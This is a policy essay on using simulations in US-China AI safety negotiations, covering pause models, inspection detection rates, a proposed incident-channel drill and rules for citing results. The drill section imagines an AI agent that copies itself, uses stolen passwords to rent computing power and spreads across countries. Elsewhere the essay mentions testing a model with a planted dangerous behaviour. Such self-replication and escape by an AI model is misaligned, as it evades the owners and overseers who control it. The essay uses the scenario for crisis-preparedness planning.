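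Fear of catastrophe gives governments a reason to pause, as in the race models, but it can also make them unwilling to punish a violation. An agreement that relies on the threat of a renewed race therefore needs governments to fear the race enough to avoid it, but not so much that they would never resume it.

### What the model leaves out

The cost of monitoring in Gan's model is illustrative, as are the values he gives to survival and control. Researchers could estimate some of that cost from field trials, but it is hard to see how they could measure what control of superintelligence is worth to a government. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In Gan's simulation, B can break out at the start and overtake A during the 36-month pause, yet A still reaches the most advanced AI first once A restarts. If all that matters is who reaches the most advanced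 AI first, B's breakout isn't decisive and the response window loses much of its importance.

The benefit of the pause is also uncertain. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the other programme carries on, the pause reduces the risk from 99% to 79%.

Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that a false alarm ends the pause and starts a race, whether or not a country is cheating. The pause is then worth 1.35 more than the race instead of 1.5, and by the same formulas support ends near month 16. Real inspectors could do worse, as some did in Field Test 34.

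The cost of monitoring includes resources but not the loss of secrets to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Raising the cost factor from 27 to above 47 would rule out the pause from the beginning, and the loss of secrets would do this if it added about three-quarters as much to the factor as the inspections do. Leaked research could also speed up diffusion and shorten the response window.

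The model treats each review date separately and does not let governments renegotiate. Renegotiation could save the pause, for example if better equipment made monitoring cheaper or the hope of future agreements made cheating less attractive. But a known end date could weaken the pause. Abraham and colleagues point out that in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, cooperation unravels from the last round backwards. If both governments expected the pause to fail in month 19, each might start preparing to race well before then.

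### What negotiators can still learn

The date on which support ends changes with almost every assumption, so month 18.9 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. The finding that the response window shrinks is much more robust. It holds in every case Gan tested in which countries had any time to respond, and it requires only that compute grows and that the pause does not limit that growth. Negotiators who judged the safety of a pause by the gap between the two countries' best systems would not notice the window shrinking.

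A fixed inspection standard would also fail to account for B's catch-up time shrinking during the pause. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year, which is exactly how long B would need to catch up at the start. If B breaks out in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but B overtook A more than a month before they found out. Gan suggests shortening the detection deadline as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. Drafters could base the first deadlines on public estimates of compute and revise them at each review, without agreeing on what control of superintelligence is worth.

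## How should simulation be used in negotiating AI safety agreements?

No governments are known to be negotiating a pause, so there are no detection deadlines to debate yet. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents. Simulation could already help with the warnings, and with limits on AI if governments ever negotiate them.

China's account of the September summit, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), puts the next round of the US-China AI dialogue in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had already led a first round in September. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, the two sides confirmed 27 November for the next round. There is no known public account of that meeting, but it may still have taken place.

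Presidents Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that nobody gave details of their content, timing or application. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

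The incident channel is just as vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right, the most useful simulations over the next year will be drills of the channel rather than games about a pause, since talks on a pause may never start.

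### From the first position to the first review

The table follows a negotiation from its preparation to its later reviews.

| Stage | Who would run the simulation | Output that should count | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing a national position | The government, with outside experts playing its rival | Decisions that nobody at home has settled | Partly practised: officials have played AI crises, but not a draft treaty |
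| Unofficial joint games | Research institutes from both countries | Clauses that the two sides read differently | Proposed |
| A common model of limits and response times | A joint technical group | A ranking of terms that holds under both sides' assumptions | Proposed |
| Trials of verification | Each government at home, then both together | Error rates, delays and secrets exposed | Proposed |
| Drills of the incident channel | The offices that staff it | Faults that somebody then fixes | Proposed |
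| Review | A permanent joint body | Revised limits and deadlines | Proposed |

A government needs to settle its own position before it can negotiate. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese armed forces are working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and that progress has been slow amid differing views within the US administration. Trump's commerce and treasury secretaries have also disagreed over selling chips to China, so a treaty that limits chips would reopen that argument. An exercise could give both departments a draft limit and a Chinese counter-offer, and require them to agree on a response by the end of the day. RAND's Day After exercises bring out similar disagreements, but nobody in them plays China. Adding a team of specialists to play China would force the American side to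 defend its position, though it wouldn't show how the Chinese government would respond.

In Track II dialogue, experts from rival countries meet unofficially, so they can try out wording without committing their governments. The US-China understanding on human control of military AI would be a good subject for such a dialogue. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

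The organisers could write 20 short cases. In one, an AI system picks a target and an officer has ten seconds to approve the strike. In another, an officer approves a patrol in the morning and the system decides to fire in the afternoon. American and Chinese teams would separately mark whether a human was "involved" in each decision. If they disagreed about six cases, the drafters would have six specific questions to settle. The exercise would take an afternoon, and the result wouldn't depend on an umpire's opinion or on whether experts act as presidents would.

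### Which number is worth measuring?

A shared model, like those in the seabed and acid rain talks, could compare ways to give governments more time to respond to a violation. Suppose a draft treaty has inspections every three months and allows 60 days for disputes over what inspectors find. Negotiators could make the inspections monthly, or save 40 days by cutting the dispute period to 20.

The better choice depends on *d*, the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is there. If inspections come every *T* months and a violation starts at a random moment, the first inspection comes *T*/2 months later on average. Each miss adds another *T* months. If every inspection has the same independent chance of success, the average wait is

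*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

| Chance that an inspection finds the violation | Wait with quarterly inspections | Wait with monthly inspections | Time saved by monthly inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 86% | 2.0 months | 0.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 3.0 months |

Monthly inspections save more time than the shorter argument if the detection rate is below about 86%, and less if it is above. The two governments therefore don't need to agree on the rate. If American experts put it at 50% and Chinese experts at 80%, both should prefer monthly inspections. They only need to measure the rate if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 86%.

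Field trials could measure how often inspectors find hidden chips, but they would be expensive. Inspectors would have to find the chips in all of 20 trials to rule out a detection rate below 86%, by the 5% standard applied earlier to games. If they missed once, the organisers would need more trials.

The governments could begin with an easier exercise, in which testers from both countries examine the same openly available model after a third party has planted a dangerous behaviour in it. They would learn whose methods found the behaviour, and neither government would have to show the other a model of its own. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In a related proposal, Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that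 the US-China AI dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

If a treaty set limits, its annex could list the assumptions behind them, with a range for each. For example, the drafters might assume that each country's computing power takes between six and twelve months to double. If it doubled in four months, the response window would shrink faster than they had planned, and the treaty would require the parties to rerun the common model within 60 days. The parties would still have to negotiate any change to the limits, but none of them could block the review by claiming that nothing important had happened.

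### An AI agent in two countries

No known drill has tested the AI incident channel. The design below is a proposal, and officials would need to adjust its thresholds and deadlines.

In one possible scenario, a hospital group in Ohio discovers an AI agent that is copying itself and using stolen passwords to rent computing power. Hours later, a port operator in Ningbo finds what looks like the same agent. Neither government knows who released it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote about such a case in November and found it unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

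Only the drill's controllers, half from each country, know where the agent came from. Before each run they draw one of four origins at random: a failed test at an American company, a failed test at a Chinese company, criminals in a third country, or a secret operation by one of the two governments. Officials may object to including the last origin, but without it the players would learn to trust every reassuring message, and a guilty government could use the channel to calm its victim.

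The players in a simulation should include the people who would answer a warning call in a real crisis. Since Bessent and He lead the dialogue, the simulation could measure how long a warning takes to get from finance officials to a military commander.

#### When to send a warning

The threshold has to work before anyone knows the agent's origin. A government would send a warning if it had good reason to believe that:

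- an AI agent was running on computers without their owners' permission;
- whoever operated it was unknown or had lost control of it; and
- it had reached computers in the other country, or essential services such as hospitals or power at home.

The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked websites, including an Australian government data portal. Under this threshold, Washington would have to warn Beijing only if those agents also reached Chinese computers or essential services in the United States. Negotiators who want warnings about incidents like this one could extend the last condition to computers in any foreign country, but that would also produce more warnings about minor incidents. The controllers would include decoys in some runs, such as ordinary criminal software directed by a person, to test whether officials can distinguish them from incidents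 caused by AI agents.

#### The first message

The affected government would send a short message, such as:

> An AI agent is operating without permission on hospital computers in our country. We first saw it at 02:00 UTC today. We do not know who released it and have not concluded that any government is responsible. It has connected to computers in your country. We are disconnecting the affected machines. Please call back within one hour to confirm receipt. We will write again by 14:00 UTC.

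The message tells the recipient why hospital networks are going offline, so that the shutdown doesn't look like preparation for a conflict. It gives a time for the next message because several hours of silence might otherwise seem hostile. The sender doesn't declare the other government innocent, since it may have to retract that a day later.

| Hours after discovery | Step | What would count as success |
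| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The company tells its government | The duty officer applies the threshold correctly and doesn't report a decoy |
| 6 | The government sends the first message | The recipients can restate what the sender knows, doesn't know and wants |
| 7 | The other government calls back | It catches any forged message before acting on it |
| 12 | Both governments send technical evidence | Investigators use it to find copies of the agent that they had missed |
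| 24 | Investigators from both countries talk directly | Neither government has retaliated or raised its military alert level |
| 72 | Each government gives its view of the origin | Each also gives its degree of confidence, and its evidence supports it |

The early deadlines are short because the agent is spreading. If it starts on 100 computers and the number doubles every six hours, it will be on 200 when the first message is due, 1,600 after a day, and about 410,000 by hour 72. A government that waited to identify the culprit before sending a warning would lose most of the time in which the warning could help.

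Correctly guessing the origin should not count as success, because the controllers decide how many clues to leave. A peaceful ending should not count either if the script made peace easy.

#### Sharing evidence

At hour 12, each side would report the network addresses the agent had contacted, the stolen accounts it had used, how it had got in, and what had stopped it. Neither would have to hand over an AI model or a plan of the hospital's network. Copies of the agent's files would be less useful than copies of ordinary malware, because an agent may be able to rewrite its own code.

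Records can be false, as the attempt to falsify logs at Hugging Face showed. The best evidence may be records of connections between the two countries, because computers at both ends can keep them. If the American and Chinese records of a connection match, someone would have had to alter both to deceive the investigators, but the investigators still couldn't tell from the match who released the agent.

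#### When the channel fails

During the drill, the controllers would forge a message from one government to the other and release a news report blaming China for the attack. In at least one run, nobody would answer the call. This has a precedent. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but rarely used it afterwards. The players would therefore need another route, perhaps through an embassy, and the controllers would time how long they took to use it.

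Drills would need to be repeated, because staff change and governments revise their procedures. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Their armed forces already do something similar for maritime safety. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to review rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). AI drills could follow a similar twice-yearly schedule, and each could start with the faults found in the previous one.

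### How simulations could be misused in talks

A joint game lets each side study the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because this view is public, Chinese officials have a reason to stay away or to order their players to reveal nothing. The organisers could limit what each side learns by using imaginary countries with invented numbers of chips. This would make the game less realistic and therefore much less useful for predicting behaviour, though players could still find ambiguous clauses. Players may also conceal how their government would act, which is another reason not to treat a joint game as a forecast.

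Sponsors can design a game or trial to get the result they want, as the Heritage Foundation's missile defence games illustrate. In an inspection trial, a delegation has reason to plant violations that are easy to find if it wants a treaty, or impossible to find if it opposes one. Each side could design half of the violations, and the organisers could report the results for each half separately, because an average of 50% would mean very little if inspectors found 90% of one half and 10% of the other.

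Precise numbers are also dangerous because people can easily quote them without their assumptions. A delegate may hear that a pause holds for 19 months in Gan's model but never learn how much different payoffs would change that figure. Modelers can reduce this risk by presenting a range or a ranking, though a politician may still ask for one number.

Repeated practice with one scenario can also mislead. Officials who have rehearsed three accidental escapes may assume that the next real incident is an accident, which could be disastrous if it is an attack. Drawing the incident's origin at random should help, but it can't prepare officials for something outside the four possibilities, such as the threat Kosygin sent over the hotline in 1967.

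These problems are worse for countries that can't check the simulations. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico, reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham hopes to use the UK's G20 presidency to agree an AI safety "pact" at a leaders' summit in Manchester next November. Many possible members have no frontier AI company and few experts who could examine a simulation of one. If such a government can't rerun the calculation, it has to trust the result or reject it. Participants could pay into a common fund so that each government could hire analysts of its choice, though American and Chinese companies would still have the best data.

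Finally, a government that doesn't want an agreement can delay it by asking for another study. On the fastest of METR's trends, the length of the tasks that AI can complete roughly quadruples in six months, so a six-month delay could make a capability limit obsolete. The parties could agree in advance that a clause takes effect on a fixed date unless a trial misses a specified mark, so that a government that wanted more time would have to point to a failed trial.

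### Should a treaty wait for the tests?

One view is that simulation should only be advisory. Leaders are responsible for a treaty, and they cannot learn from a game whether a rival will keep its word. If a model's output automatically set a limit, negotiators would argue about the inputs instead, and whoever controlled the model would have power that no parliament had granted. If passing a simulated test were compulsory, any government able to make the test fail could also use it as a veto.

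The case for testing verification before signing an agreement is that a country would be taking a large risk if it stopped its own AI development in reliance on an untested inspection system. Field Test 34 showed that even trained inspectors could do badly when their hosts were trying to fool them. Faults are also easier to admit before signing, when nobody has yet promised voters that the inspections work.

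Each view is right about a different kind of simulation. Inspectors' detection rates and the time a warning takes can be measured, so a treaty can reasonably make them conditions. Predictions of whether a government will cheat and models that depend on the value of controlling superintelligence don't have a track record that would justify this, so they should remain advice.

How much evidence a measure needs before it starts also depends on how much harm its failure could do. The incident channel should open before it is perfected, because even a slow warning is usually better than none and officials can improve the channel through drills. Governments could also start declaring their known data centres without waiting for a trial. A long halt to development needs much stronger evidence, since a hidden violation could leave the honest party far behind. If the danger seemed too urgent to wait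 for that evidence, the parties could agree to a short halt that either could reverse, and run the trials during it.

### Rules for citing a result

Suppose a delegate says that a draft treaty held in nine games out of ten, but the organisers had started 24 games. They excluded 14 because players misunderstood the rules, ran out of time or behaved "unrealistically". The treaty held in only five of the excluded games, so it held in 14 of the 24 overall, or 58%. Some of the exclusions may have been sensible, but the other delegation can't judge them without knowing about them.

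Negotiators could adopt a rule that nobody may cite a simulation in the talks without disclosing the following.

| What to disclose | What an omission could hide |
| --- | --- |
| Assumptions, including anything the umpire decided | Inspectors succeeded because the rules said they would |
| Number of runs planned, started and finished | The result comes from a single game |
| The players' nationalities and jobs, and any use of language models | Americans, or a program, played the Chinese government |
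| Who paid for the work and who designed it | The sponsor had already taken a side |
| Failed, abandoned and excluded runs, with reasons | The treaty collapsed in the runs left out |
| Results with different inputs | A small change reverses the conclusion |

The organisers should give both delegations their plan before the first run, including what would count as failure. Otherwise the organisers could choose the measure of success after seeing which measure favoured their side. They could also remove players' names so that junior officials feel free to contradict senior ones.

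Governments will keep some of their games secret, often for good reasons. They could still use those games to prepare their own positions, but under this rule they couldn't cite the results to persuade the other side. If a delegation cited a result, the other side could choose one assumption to change and ask for the game to be run again. If the delegation refused, it would have to withdraw the result.
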